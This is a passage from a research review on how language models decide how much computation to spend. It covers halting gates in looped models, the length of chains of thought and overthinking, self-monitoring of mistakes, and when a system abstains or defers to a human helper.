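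On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 66 per cent with an average of 2.5 loops, compared with 67.35 per cent with all four. Before the gate's second round of training, the model scored about 64 per cent with the same average number of loops. A rule that needs no training, which stops when the internal vector changes by less than a set amount, came within one or two points of the best gate.

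Geiping and colleagues' looped model Huginn also stops without a trained gate. According to Pagadala's *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026), it stops when the KL divergence between successive predictions falls below 0.0005, meaning that the probabilities have barely changed. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) tested both models' rules on school-level word problems. Each rule gave higher accuracy than a fixed number of loops equal to the rule's average.

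Trained gates don't clearly beat simpler rules on these larger models either. Popescu and colleagues compared Ouro's gate with the best simple rule for each combination of two model sizes and six benchmarks. The simple rule was more accurate in five of the twelve comparisons and used fewer loops in seven. Pagadala trained a separate classifier to predict whether Ouro's current answer would ever change again. The classifier saved 5.3 percentage points more of the four-loop budget than the gate under one method of choosing thresholds, and 2.2 points less under another. It had no demonstrable advantage over the KL rule. On a social reasoning test not used in its development, it stopped too early on most questions and lost 3.3 points of accuracy. Pagadala also points out that Ouro's released code always runs all four loops and uses the gate only to choose which loop's prediction to output, so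 it saves no computation.

Extra loops can reduce accuracy. The 1.4-billion-parameter model's MMLU score fell from 67.5 per cent at four loops to 64.5 at eight, beyond the depth it was trained for. The reasoning version of the larger model fell from 76.4 to 39.3 per cent on olympiad problems.

In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) examined every loop of eight models. In six of them, the leading candidate after the first loop was already the final one for 76 to 89 per cent of generated tokens. Ouro's gate signalled a stop three to four loops after that point. The leading candidate changed about as often on easy mathematics problems as on hard ones, with a difference of less than 0.08 changes per token between the easiest and hardest levels.

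That last result is compatible with the advantage of adaptive depth on word problems, though the two seem to conflict. A hard problem may consist mostly of tokens that are easy to predict, and a stopping rule can run fewer loops on those without responding to the difficulty of the whole problem. There could also be a few tokens at which two answers competed, but too few to show up in the average.

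### What the stopping signals measure

These signals fall into four kinds. The first is confidence in the output, which CALM's first rule uses. The second is convergence, where the state or the prediction has stopped changing, as in Huginn. The third is predicted benefit, which the Ouro gate's second round of training targets. The fourth is a learned correlate of difficulty, which is any feature that happened to go with a need for more steps during training, such as the length of an expression or the space after a word. A gate may rely on such a correlate even if its designer intended the gate to predict benefit.

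None of them measures conflict directly. The table shows how each would respond in three invented cases, compared with a rule that keeps computing when two incompatible answers are both strongly active.

| Signal | Two strong answers in a stable tie | Stable wrong answer, no active rival | Many weak guesses, no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the output | Continue | Stop | Continue |
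| Convergence | Stop | Stop | Stop once they settle |
| Predicted benefit | Continue if another step could break the tie | Stop if more steps would change nothing | Stop |
| Learned correlate of difficulty | Depends on training | Depends on training | Depends on training |
| Conflict | Continue | Stop | Stop |

A model's predictions can converge while a conflict remains unresolved. In a stable tie, the KL divergence is zero, as is the measure of disagreement between layers, so the model stops. A prediction can also change a great deal without any contest over the answer. Luo and Yu (2026) explain why in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*. Suppose "blue" scores 5, "red" 4 and "green" −6. Raising every score by 2 changes no comparison between them, and raising "green" by 6 still leaves it far behind. But raising "red" by only 1.5 changes the answer from "blue" to "red".

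Luo and Yu compared two tests of whether another answer could still overtake the leading one in Huginn and Ouro, using 32 questions from each of two benchmarks. The first test uses only the size of the relative score changes, while the second also uses which answers gain and how far behind they are. The second test showed that the leading answer was safe earlier, by 22 to 34 per cent of the total depth. It can't serve as a stopping rule because it requires the final scores, but the gap between the tests shows that the size of a change is a poor indicator of whether the leading answer could be overtaken.

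Large internal changes may even be a good sign. Furuya and Tanimura (2026) found in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* that reasoning models' internal vectors changed more from token to token in correct solutions than in incorrect ones, especially in mathematics. The finding concerns successive tokens of written reasoning, so it may not apply to loops.

In *Agentic Control in Variational Language Models*, Ruffenach (2026) used signals that are somewhat closer to measures of conflict. The model's internal computation varies randomly, so several passes over the same input can give different predictions. A controller uses the resulting uncertainty to choose whether to answer, run more passes, retrieve information or withhold an answer. One of the measures, mutual information, works like the Jensen–Shannon divergence described earlier but compares passes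 instead of layers. It therefore detects disagreement between passes but misses cases where each pass is evenly split between the same answers. Ruffenach reports that quality improved enough to justify the extra actions, but the test involved predicting words in stories, not choosing between contradictory answers.

### Converging on a wrong answer

These signals conflict most clearly on puzzles. The hierarchical reasoning model, a network that repeatedly updates an internal state, solves 55 per cent of a set of extremely hard Sudokus. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tracked that state across updates. In some failures it wandered or oscillated, while in others it settled at a fixed point, where another update leaves it unchanged, but encoded a wrong grid. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) calls such states spurious fixed points.

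At a spurious fixed point, a convergence rule stops the network as if it had solved the puzzle. Confidence may not help if the network assigns a high probability to each wrong digit. An accurate prediction of the benefit of further computation would also favour stopping, because repeating the same update can't change anything. Ren and Liu interpret these states as local optima of an error measure that counts conflicts in the puzzle. A count of repeated digits in rows, columns and boxes would reveal the error when the other signals did not.

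This conflict differs from the one in the Stroop task. The grid contradicts the rules of Sudoku, but the network may not have a second digit active for any cell. Detecting the contradiction wouldn't make further loops useful, because the network needs a new starting point. Ren and Liu raised accuracy to 96.9 per cent partly by making more attempts, with random variation in the inputs and in training. They also added easier puzzles to the training data, because the original network sometimes failed on puzzles with only one empty cell.

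In their successful runs, the error often stayed flat for many steps and then suddenly dropped to zero, so recent progress did not reliably predict whether more steps would help. A gate that stopped when the last step brought no improvement would have ended some of these runs just before they reached the solution.

Quick convergence is therefore of little use unless training has made the right answers stable. Training evidently did so in *Solve the Loop* (2026), which explicitly trained a small model to reach a fixed point. The model solved 91.4 per cent of hard Sudokus and 93.1 per cent of hard mazes. By contrast, *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) increased the input's influence on each update of a maze solver far beyond its trained level, and the network converged within a few steps to a single state that no longer solved the maze.

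Combining signals can help a network decide when to stop. In *S-AI-Recursive*, Slaoui (2026) let a solver stop only if its state had settled and its uncertainty was low. This prevented it from stopping too early on misleading plateaus, as it did under a rule based on convergence alone. The combined rule had no such advantage when the same noise affected all the signals, and it would presumably fail when the solver was confident in a wrong answer.

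### Do incongruent inputs take more steps?

Some small models of human cognition take longer when the inputs conflict. *How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times* (Prabhakaran, Grasemann and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stroop network built from two grids of units, one for 16 colours and one for their names. Distant units in a grid inhibit each other. The network updates until the entropy over the names falls below 1 bit, then names the colour. The researchers set this threshold by hand.

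The network was right on every congruent trial and on 83 per cent of incongruent ones. Correct answers took about 55 more steps on incongruent trials than on congruent ones. Trials without any word took 36 more steps than congruent ones, so about two thirds of the difference comes from the help that a matching word provides, and the mismatch adds only the remaining 19 steps. Competition between the names keeps the entropy high for longer, so the delay occurs without a conflict monitor, as it did in the earlier Stroop simulation. *A computational model of inhibitory control in frontal cortex and basal ganglia* (2011) also reports slower responses and more errors on incongruent trials in a simulation of brain circuits.

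The studies of looped language models described above used standard benchmarks, arithmetic and puzzles. None reports whether a model takes more loops when its inputs contradict each other, so it is unknown whether these models show this congruency effect in computation.

The experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could give Ouro or Huginn a passage, tell it to ignore the passage, and ask for a fact it has learned. The passage would support the remembered answer, contradict it or be about something else. The researchers would count the loops the model runs before stopping at the first token of the answer. Ouro has only four loops, so the gate's cumulative probability after each loop would be more informative than the count. The unrelated passage would be a baseline, like the trials without a word, and would show whether contradiction adds loops or agreement reduces them. Questions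 about facts the model never learned would show whether uncertainty alone adds loops, and multi-step questions without contradictions would show whether difficulty alone does.

The passages would still differ in wording. To avoid this, researchers could borrow the design of Pham, Borkakoty and Hou and train two copies of a looped model on different biographies of the same invented people. The same passage would then contradict what one copy had learned and agree with what the other had learned.

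Researchers should also record the answer after every loop, whether or not the model would have stopped there, much as in the forced-response experiments with people. If accuracy after a contradictory passage started low and caught up in later loops, the extra computation would be resolving the conflict. If it never caught up, a gate that accurately predicts the benefit of more loops would not continue, so the lack of extra loops would not show that the model had failed to represent the conflict.

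Finally, the researchers could take the internal changes proposed earlier for testing a model's reports, make them between two loops, and record when the model stops. Weakening both answers equally would be especially useful, because it should delay stopping if the model's stopping rule is based on confidence but not if it is based on conflict.

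## Longer chains of thought: what triggers them and when they help

Most reasoning models spend extra computation by writing more text, not by running their layers again on the same token. They start their answer after producing a special token that marks the end of the reasoning. They need no halting unit because this token has a probability at every position, and anything that changes that probability changes how long they reason.

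### How training sets the length

Reasoning models mostly learn these probabilities through reinforcement learning on outcomes. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, use a common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which gives each attempt an advantage:

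A = (r − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Here r is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all attempts at the same problem. Suppose two of eight attempts are right and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. The right attempts have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the right attempts, including any detours or "wait", and lowers it for those in the wrong attempts. This reward does not depend on length, but chains will tend to grow if longer attempts are right more often.

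Developers can try to shorten chains of thought by penalising length in the reward. He and colleagues tested the simplest rule, which divides the length of the reasoning by the maximum allowed and subtracts the result from the reward. With a maximum of 10,000 tokens, a right answer gets 0.8 after 2,000 tokens and 0.2 after 8,000. A wrong answer gets −0.2 and −0.8 at the same lengths, so the rule also rewards giving up early on a problem the model can't solve. In a model with 4 billion parameters, chains became shorter at first and then longer again, mainly because wrong answers got longer. They suspect that the pressure to be brief had made the model less able to complete a solution. When they rewarded length instead, chains grew as intended, but later in training the model also reasoned in circles more as they grew.

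OpenAI also lets users set the reasoning effort of its models, which changes how much they write before answering. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that reasoning made up 76.7 per cent of GPT-5.5's costs on a set of hard science questions at high effort, and 85.5 per cent at the next level up. At any given setting, a model still writes more on some questions than on others. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) compared this variation with how demanding the same problems are for people. In two open-weight OpenAI models, changing the effort setting did not change how closely the amount of writing matched the demands on people. The setting apparently limits how much the models write without improving how they divide that writing among problems.

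Developers can also train a model to choose whether to reason at all. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) did this in *AdaThinking-E* with a model that answers questions about documents. The model's first token switches reasoning on or off, because questions such as "Which department issued this memo?" don't require reasoning. Under ordinary GRPO, the model soon stopped reasoning altogether. The researchers attribute this to how GRPO divides the reward among an attempt's tokens, which gives each token in a short answer a larger share.

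They solved this by rewarding the switch token separately. Early in training, the reward favours high entropy between the two options, so that the model tries both on each question. Later it favours low entropy, so that the model commits to one. The reward also depends on how accurate the model is with and without reasoning. It favours reasoning if the model does badly both ways, and answering directly if the model does about equally well both ways. The entropy here measures indecision about whether to reason, not about the answer. The model could learn to switch reasoning on when two answers compete, but also for other reasons, such as a large table on the page.

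### What length tracks

Difficulty is the obvious candidate for what triggers longer chains of thought. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that combines several kinds of thinking, found that token use rose steadily and roughly exponentially with question difficulty in essentially every model tested. Chains also tend to be longer on problems that take people longer. De Varda and colleagues reported this in 2025 for a range of tasks, and *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found it for problems that require inferring the best explanation. In the 2026 study, people took longer on questions with more text (a correlation of 0.669), so the researchers removed the effect of question length from both response times and token counts. The correlation between the two remained highly significant for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model.

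This agreement is weaker evidence about conflict than it may appear, because people slow down both when two answers compete and when a problem has more steps. A model that wrote one sentence per step would match their response times without any conflict. Critics of de Varda and colleagues have also asked whether the written chains are real work or only a performance. The reply was that a chain's length can predict human effort even if the chain isn't a faithful record of the model's reasoning.

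The length of a chain of thought can also change when the problem stays the same. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) added distracting text to the prompts of several models. In Qwen3.5-27B, a few hundred extra tokens shortened the reasoning by 18 per cent on average, and longer additions by 50 per cent. Accuracy fell mostly on problems of medium and high difficulty, where the model presumably needed the reasoning it left out. A short chain is therefore not reliable evidence that a problem was easy for the model.

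Another mismatch appears with unanswerable questions. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) used school mathematics problems with one necessary number removed and common-sense questions that nobody could settle. The response times of 83 people did not clearly differ between answerable and unanswerable questions. Reasoning models wrote at least as much on the unanswerable ones and probably more, though the researchers put the probability of a real difference at only 85 per cent. Versions of the models without reasoning training showed no clear difference in length, so the training is the likely cause.

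A missing number doesn't create two rival answers, so conflict is a poor explanation for any extra length here. The models needed at most about a quarter of the chain to identify the missing information, but they kept reasoning. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the text contained the result of monitoring, but the models did not use it for control. When Tsvilodub and colleagues penalized reasoning that continued after the missing information had been identified, chains became 44 per cent shorter on average and the models became better at withholding an answer.

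In *DyCon*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal vectors to predict how difficult the rest of a problem was. They fitted a linear formula to the vectors recorded at the end of each reasoning step in 600 mathematics problems. They measured difficulty as ln(1 + r), rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, where r is the number of tokens the model had yet to write. The predictions were accurate on new problems, which shows that a model's internal state predicts how much longer it will reason. That length could reflect the difficulty of the problem, but also a habit of checking every answer twice.

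The signal is still useful for controlling how long a model reasons. When it was low, Tu and colleagues made words such as "wait" less likely. On one standard set of problems, a model with 7 billion parameters stayed at 92 per cent accuracy while writing 18.7 per cent fewer tokens. In a separate test, they asked models to rate the remaining difficulty from 1 to 3 after each step, and the average rating fell as the reasoning went on. That test doesn't define difficulty by length, but a model could also give lower ratings simply because a long solution is usually near its end.

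None of these comparisons varies conflict while holding difficulty constant. The experiment proposed earlier for looped models would do so if researchers counted reasoning tokens instead of loops. If passages that contradict what the model has learned lengthened its reasoning, but equally hard questions without a contradiction did not, conflict would be the best explanation.

### Where extra length helps

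Many training methods give harder questions more tokens. A study by He and colleagues tested whether the extra tokens help on those questions. Three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters answered each mathematics question many times. The study classed a question as hard if at most 25 per cent of the answers were right, easy if more than 75 per cent were, and partly solvable otherwise. Length mattered mainly for the partly solvable questions. Accuracy on these was highest when the reasoning was about as long as the average successful attempt, or slightly shorter, and fell when it was much longer or much shorter. A rule that gives harder questions more tokens would therefore use the most on questions the model usually gets wrong at any length.

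Part of this pattern follows from the method. If a model almost never answers a question correctly, its accuracy can't vary much with length. He and colleagues also measured length relative to the successful attempts, which makes accuracy more likely to peak near the average length of those attempts. The practical point still holds, because by Russell and Wefald's rule, tokens that can't change the outcome have no value.

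The result may also bear on conflict. Separate attempts at a partly solvable question disagree, as they would if two answers were competing inside the model. If so, longer reasoning might help most where there is conflict to resolve. But attempts also disagree when a model makes occasional slips in a long calculation. To tell these cases apart, one could check whether the wrong attempts mostly give the same answer or many different ones.

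He and colleagues used their finding to build a training method that needs no measure of difficulty or conflict. It splits the model's attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The reward then favours shorter or longer attempts, depending on which half has more correct answers. If the halves tie, length doesn't affect the reward. Accuracy on a recent competition was up to 4 percentage points higher than with plain GRPO, and one model used 37 per cent fewer tokens than before training. Like the retrained gate in the Ouro models, this method estimates the benefit of more computation.

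Models write much of their reasoning after they could already have answered, which researchers call overthinking. In *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided a 7-billion-parameter model's chains into segments at points of high entropy, removed segments from the end and made the model answer. Removing the last segment saved 26.8 per cent of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 92.8 to 92.6 per cent. Removing the last four saved 67.4 per cent but lowered accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, so some of the later reasoning was necessary for some problems.

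### Whether "wait" means anything

Jiang and colleagues also found that the words where entropy was highest were mostly ones such as "maybe", "perhaps", "wait" and "check", not mathematical terms. These words don't necessarily show that the model has detected a conflict, because entropy at that position measures uncertainty about the next word. A model may assign a high probability to one answer and still divide the probability of the next word among "so", "wait" and "let me check", just as it may divide it between "sofa" and "couch".

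*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) tested whether words such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe" matter by making them less likely in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy on mathematics problems barely changed, and the model wrote about 1,000 fewer tokens per response. In another test, inserting a single "wait" made the word up to a hundred times more likely to appear again over the next 20 positions, so its repetition looks more like a habit than a response to the problem.

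Newer results limit that conclusion. Tu and colleagues compared their method with one that always suppresses such words. With that method, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell on all six mathematics tests. It lost only 2.4 points on the standard set, but 10 points on each of two sets from a difficult competition. Those two sets have only 30 problems each, so 10 points is three problems. Still, the drop across all six tests suggests that some of the reasoning after a "wait" helps, particularly when the problem is hard.

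d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro asked whether models change course at the right moments. They collected more than a million chains of thought and used GPT-4o to find those in which the model abandoned one strategy for another, typically after a cue such as "wait". Only 6.3 per cent contained such a shift. In mathematics, a model with 1.5 billion parameters was right in 14.4 per cent of chains with a shift and 32.7 per cent of those without.

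A model has more reason to change strategy when its first attempt is failing, so this gap does not mean that changing strategy is harmful. Comparing chains on the same problem reduced the gap to 8.3 points, but those chains may still differ in how badly they had gone before the shift. The result nevertheless makes it unlikely that spontaneous shifts reliably correct mistakes.

The shifts were also not consistently linked to uncertainty. When average entropy was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a shift roughly doubled in cryptic crosswords and rose by a fifth in sliding-block puzzles, but fell by about 40 per cent in mathematics. The crosswords come closest to a test of conflict, because a cryptic clue has a misleading surface reading as well as the intended one. But the researchers did not compare these clues with equally hard ones that lack a misleading reading.

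A model's internal activity may be more informative than the words it writes. Furuya and Tanimura measured the change between successive internal vectors and found that it was higher in correct solutions. The measure still distinguished correct from incorrect solutions among chains of similar length, so chains with the same number of tokens can differ in the processing behind them. It doesn't show whether that processing involved rival answers.

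### Making doubt trigger more thought

If models rarely reconsider at the right time, perhaps an added cue can prompt them to. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had the small model answer each question, then ran it again with the cue "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent. Out of 320,000 pairs of answers, 50,574 changed from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. In crosswords, accuracy rose by only 0.45 percentage points, as almost as many answers became wrong as became right.

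These figures include every question, whether or not the model was uncertain. The researchers report larger gains among the fifth of responses with the highest entropy. This supports using entropy to decide when to prompt a model again, but uncertain answers are also more likely to be wrong, so there are more errors to correct. The gain may also come from the extra reasoning the cue prompts rather than the doubt it expresses. Testing a neutral cue of the same length would help separate these two effects.

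*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) included a control of this kind. Four models with 7 to 15 billion parameters, none trained as reasoning models, solved mathematics problems in numbered steps. After each step, they rated their confidence numerically in that step and in the solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5 located the first mistake without seeing these ratings. It chose the same step as Theron in 28 of the 30 solutions that Theron marked by hand. The analysis covered only problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so the model was capable of a better answer.

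The models did not detect their mistakes. Their average confidence at the first wrong step was between 95 and 99.9 per cent. Llama's confidence in the solution so far dropped by 10 points or more at 8.7 per cent of its first mistakes, but also at 4.1 per cent of comparable correct steps. In the other three models, such drops accompanied at most 1.6 per cent of mistakes. After Theron adjusted for mistakes being more common late in a solution, confidence was no better or only slightly better than chance at distinguishing wrong steps from correct ones (AUROC 0.50 to 0.56).

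Theron then stopped the solutions at a wrong step, replaced both confidence figures with either 95 or 10 per cent, and let the model continue. The two versions differed only in the confidence stated. Theron did the same at correct steps in sound solutions. The table shows how often the final answer was right.

| Model | Wrong step, marked 95% | Wrong step, marked 10% | Correct step, marked 95% | Correct step, marked 10% |
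|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

The low confidence figure led every model to repair more mistakes, even though it didn't identify the errors, and also to spoil some correct solutions. Both effects were mostly larger when the prompt told the model to re-examine its work whenever confidence fell below 50 per cent. With that instruction, Phi-4 repaired 38.5 per cent of the wrong solutions, while Llama's success rate after a correct step fell to 53.4 per cent, 22.8 points below its result with the high figure.

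An outside program could supply the doubt by flagging suspicious steps, but it would help only if enough of its flags were right. The share at which gains and losses balance is

break-even share = loss at correct steps / (gain at wrong steps + loss at correct steps)

For Llama without the extra instruction, this is 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0), or 56 per cent. With the instruction, it ranged from about 20 per cent for Phi-4 to 81 per cent for Mistral, though the Phi-4 figure is based on only a few solutions. False alarms also add up over several steps. If a program wrongly flagged 5 per cent of correct steps, it would get through five correct steps in a row without flagging any only 77 per cent of the time.

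Theron's counts also help show whether "wait" reflects an internal signal. When instructed to re-examine, Llama used words of reconsideration in 92.3 per cent of continuations after a wrong step marked 10 per cent, and in 91.7 per cent after a correct step with the same mark. The figures were 83.5 per cent in both cases for Phi-4, and 46.7 and 42.0 per cent for Qwen. Use of these words depended on the number and the instruction, almost regardless of whether the step was wrong.

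The models could still have registered their mistakes in some form that did not affect the percentages they stated. Theron did not examine their token probabilities or internal vectors. A separate check after the solution might also work better. Kumaran and colleagues found an evaluative signal after finished answers, which suggests this. Models trained to reason may also monitor themselves better than these four. The experiment does show that a model can respond to written doubt without being able to produce that doubt when it is needed.

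### When more reasoning makes answers worse

In the drift-diffusion model, waiting longer lowers accuracy when the evidence leans towards the wrong answer. Language models can show a similar pattern, called inverse scaling, in which accuracy falls as the amount of reasoning grows. Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, tested for it with questions that have no determinable answer, such as forecasts of one-off events and questions about invented scientific instruments. Seven models answered 31 of these questions and 14 control questions on simple arithmetic and probability. One prompt asked for a direct answer, and four others asked the model to reason first, with limits ranging from "3 steps or fewer" to none. Each model answered every question five times under each prompt, giving 7,875 responses in total.

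When the models answered directly, they correctly chose "cannot be determined" about three quarters of the time. Bogdan estimates that asking them to reason lowered this by 17.3 percentage points (95 per cent interval 7.7 to 25.5). The control questions showed no such loss. The effect was strongest in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, which lost almost 40 points. It was less certain in the two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, and absent or reversed in the two weakest models.

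In a pilot with a 7-billion-parameter model, this happened abruptly on a question about five firms deciding whether to share data under an unpredictable regulator. The model treated the question as having no settled answer in all three of its direct answers, but in none of the twelve it gave after some reasoning. By contrast, it answered a question about an invented entity correctly only after longer reasoning.

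Because Bogdan assigned the amount of reasoning at random, the difference is good evidence that the instruction to reason caused the loss. An analysis based on the number of steps the models actually wrote found the opposite relationship, but it is weaker evidence of causation because that number depends on how an attempt is going. Studies that only correlate length with accuracy have the same weakness.

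It is less certain that the models reasoned badly. "Cannot be determined" was correct for all 31 questions, so anything that made models prefer a specific answer would count as an error. Twenty of the questions were forecasts, and someone who asks for step-by-step reasoning about a forecast may well want a best guess. Arithmetic problems don't control for this. Answerable questions that include "cannot be determined" as an option would be better controls, because they would show whether reasoning also makes models abandon that option when it is wrong. The questions also varied in whether they had an answer, not in whether two answers were strongly active in the model.

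*TRIAGE* (2026) reports a contrasting result. Models had to plan how many tokens to spend on each problem in a set, and some problems had no answer. With extended reasoning, their plans separated answerable from unanswerable problems better in all ten comparisons, although models still set aside tokens when every problem was unanswerable. Bogdan's models reasoned towards an answer, whereas these models had to judge which problems were worth attempting. One explanation consistent with both results is that reasoning helps a model recognise an unanswerable question only when it has been told to consider whether the question can be answered.

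More reasoning also appears to reduce accuracy on some social reasoning tasks. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, tested models on stories that require working out what one character believes about another's beliefs, up to four levels deep. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8 per cent at the lowest effort setting to 69.3 per cent at the highest. DeepSeek-R1's mistakes were concentrated in responses of about 8,000 to 10,000 characters.

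Those numbers may partly reflect a cap on response length. Gong and colleagues limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever the model allowed it, which is a little over 8,000 characters at roughly four characters per token. Mistakes begin to cluster around that length, so some responses may have run out of room before reaching an answer. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, accuracy rose from 48.1 to 70.6 per cent. Either the cap or harmful overthinking could explain that gain. On a second test, based on conversations with less deeply nested beliefs, the effort setting made hardly any difference. Models without reasoning did better there in every comparison, but by at most 5.7 points.

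The clearest declines thus come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and the largest declines have other possible explanations. *The Reasoning Tax* reports a more recent comparison, in which GPT-5.5 became slightly more accurate on the science questions at higher effort, though the gain was small for the amount of additional reasoning.

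## Abstaining and asking for help

Sometimes a model needs information that it can't get by reasoning longer. Suppose a manager tells an AI assistant to send a report today, but an earlier message says that nothing may go out until the lawyers approve it. The assistant can reread both messages to check whether they conflict, but if they do, only a person can tell it which one to follow. It can abstain by holding the report back or defer by handing the decision to the manager. Asking for clarification defers one part of the task, and the assistant continues once it has the answer.

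Refusing differs from abstaining because it depends on the request, not on the model's confidence. A model that declines to explain how to make a poison may be able to explain it. A model that thinks longer still makes the decision itself, whereas one that defers brings in someone who may know more. Abstaining and deferring often go together. Liu and colleagues, in their survey of metacognition, give the example of a clinical system that outputs "I don't know" when the evidence conflicts, which sends the case to a doctor.

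### When handing over is worth it

The classic answer is Chow's rule, from 1970. A system should defer when

probability of error > cost of deferring / cost of an error

Suppose a system loses 100 points for an error and 5 points for asking for help. It should ask when its chance of error is above 5 per cent. At 8 per cent, it would lose 8 points on average by answering, so it should ask. If it loses only 20 points for an error, the threshold rises to 25 per cent and it should answer. The same chance of error can therefore justify asking about a bank transfer but not about the title of a memo.

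*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule is optimal only for a system that knows the exact probabilities, which no real system does. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the requirement is a little weaker in practice, because the system only needs to know whether its chance of error is above or below the threshold. But an overconfident system can get even this wrong. The models that Theron tested had an average confidence of 95 per cent or more in their first wrong steps, so if they had asked for help only when their estimated chance of error was above 5 per cent, they would seldom have asked where they needed it.

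Chow's rule also assumes that the helper is always right, as *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) explains. Learning to defer drops this assumption. In the version by Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, one part of the system predicts an answer and another decides whether the system or a human expert should answer. If asking is free, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right. If asking has a cost, the system should defer when

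(system's probability of error − helper's probability of error) × cost of an error > cost of deferring

If the system again has an 8 per cent chance of error, but the helper is wrong 4 per cent of the time, deferring reduces the average loss from errors by only 4 points and still adds a penalty of 5, so the system should answer. Conflict alone can't determine whether to defer, because two contradictory documents may leave the helper as uncertain as the model. Deferring helps most when the helper has information that the model lacks, a case that Mozannar and Sontag explicitly allow for.

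The helper's error rate can also change within hours. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. They correctly cleared 82.74 per cent of healthy cases in the early morning, but only 71.70 per cent by late morning. A model that cleared 78 per cent would do worse than the radiologists in the early morning and better by late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that estimates an expert's current reliability from her recent record, and it outperformed standard methods in tests with simulated experts. The system gets feedback on her accuracy only from the cases it sends her, so it has little data for its estimate if it seldom defers.

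A signal that triggers referrals also creates work for the helper. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 2 per cent of them wrong. A signal that catches 70 per cent of errors flags 14 of the 20. If it also flags 5 per cent of the 980 correct decisions, that adds 49 false alarms. The helper receives 63 referrals, of which 14 are errors, and 6 errors go through unnoticed.

Referral is still worthwhile by Chow's rule, because about 22 per cent of the referred decisions are wrong, well above the 5 per cent threshold. Of the rest, 0.6 per cent are wrong. With a perfect helper, the total penalty falls from 2,000 points to 915. With a helper who gets one case in ten wrong, 1 or 2 of the referred errors remain and about 5 of the correct decisions that were referred become errors. Around 12 of the 1,000 decisions are then wrong, compared with 20 without referral.

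Referrals become less worthwhile as the system improves. If only 0.2 per cent of its decisions were wrong, the same signal would produce about 51 referrals, with one or two real errors among them. That is less than 3 per cent, too few to justify the referrals. A helper who finds almost nothing wrong may also stop looking closely.

### Whether confidence drives abstention

These rules describe what a system should do with an estimate of its own error. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) examines whether language models use such an estimate when they abstain. The researchers gave four models (GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B) the same 1,000 difficult, four-option factual questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. They left out a fifth model, Llama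 3.1 70B, because it abstained only 4 per cent of the time.

In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four answers. The researchers measured each model's confidence by the probability it gave its chosen answer, adjusted using 1,000 other questions to match how often the model was right. In a separate prompt, they showed the model its answer and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. The models could not abstain when either measure was taken, so the option to abstain could not influence the results.

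In the second phase, the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer and told the models to choose a new fifth option if none was clearly right. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 per cent of the questions. Its confidence in the first phase predicted when it would abstain, and had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, the availability of relevant information on Wikipedia, or the question's topic and wording. At the fitted threshold of 77 per cent confidence, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain. The chance of abstaining fell gradually, by about 12 points for every 10-point rise in confidence.

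Under Chow's rule, a threshold of 77 per cent would make sense if asking for help were 23 per cent as bad as making an error. The policy was too cautious for ordinary use. Compared with the first phase, GPT-4o gave 229 fewer wrong answers but also 337 fewer right ones, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose only from 63.7 to 69.1 per cent. Some of this caution may come from the prompt's warning, which was misleading because every question had a correct answer. A model that believed the warning might have chosen 5 to mean "none of the above".

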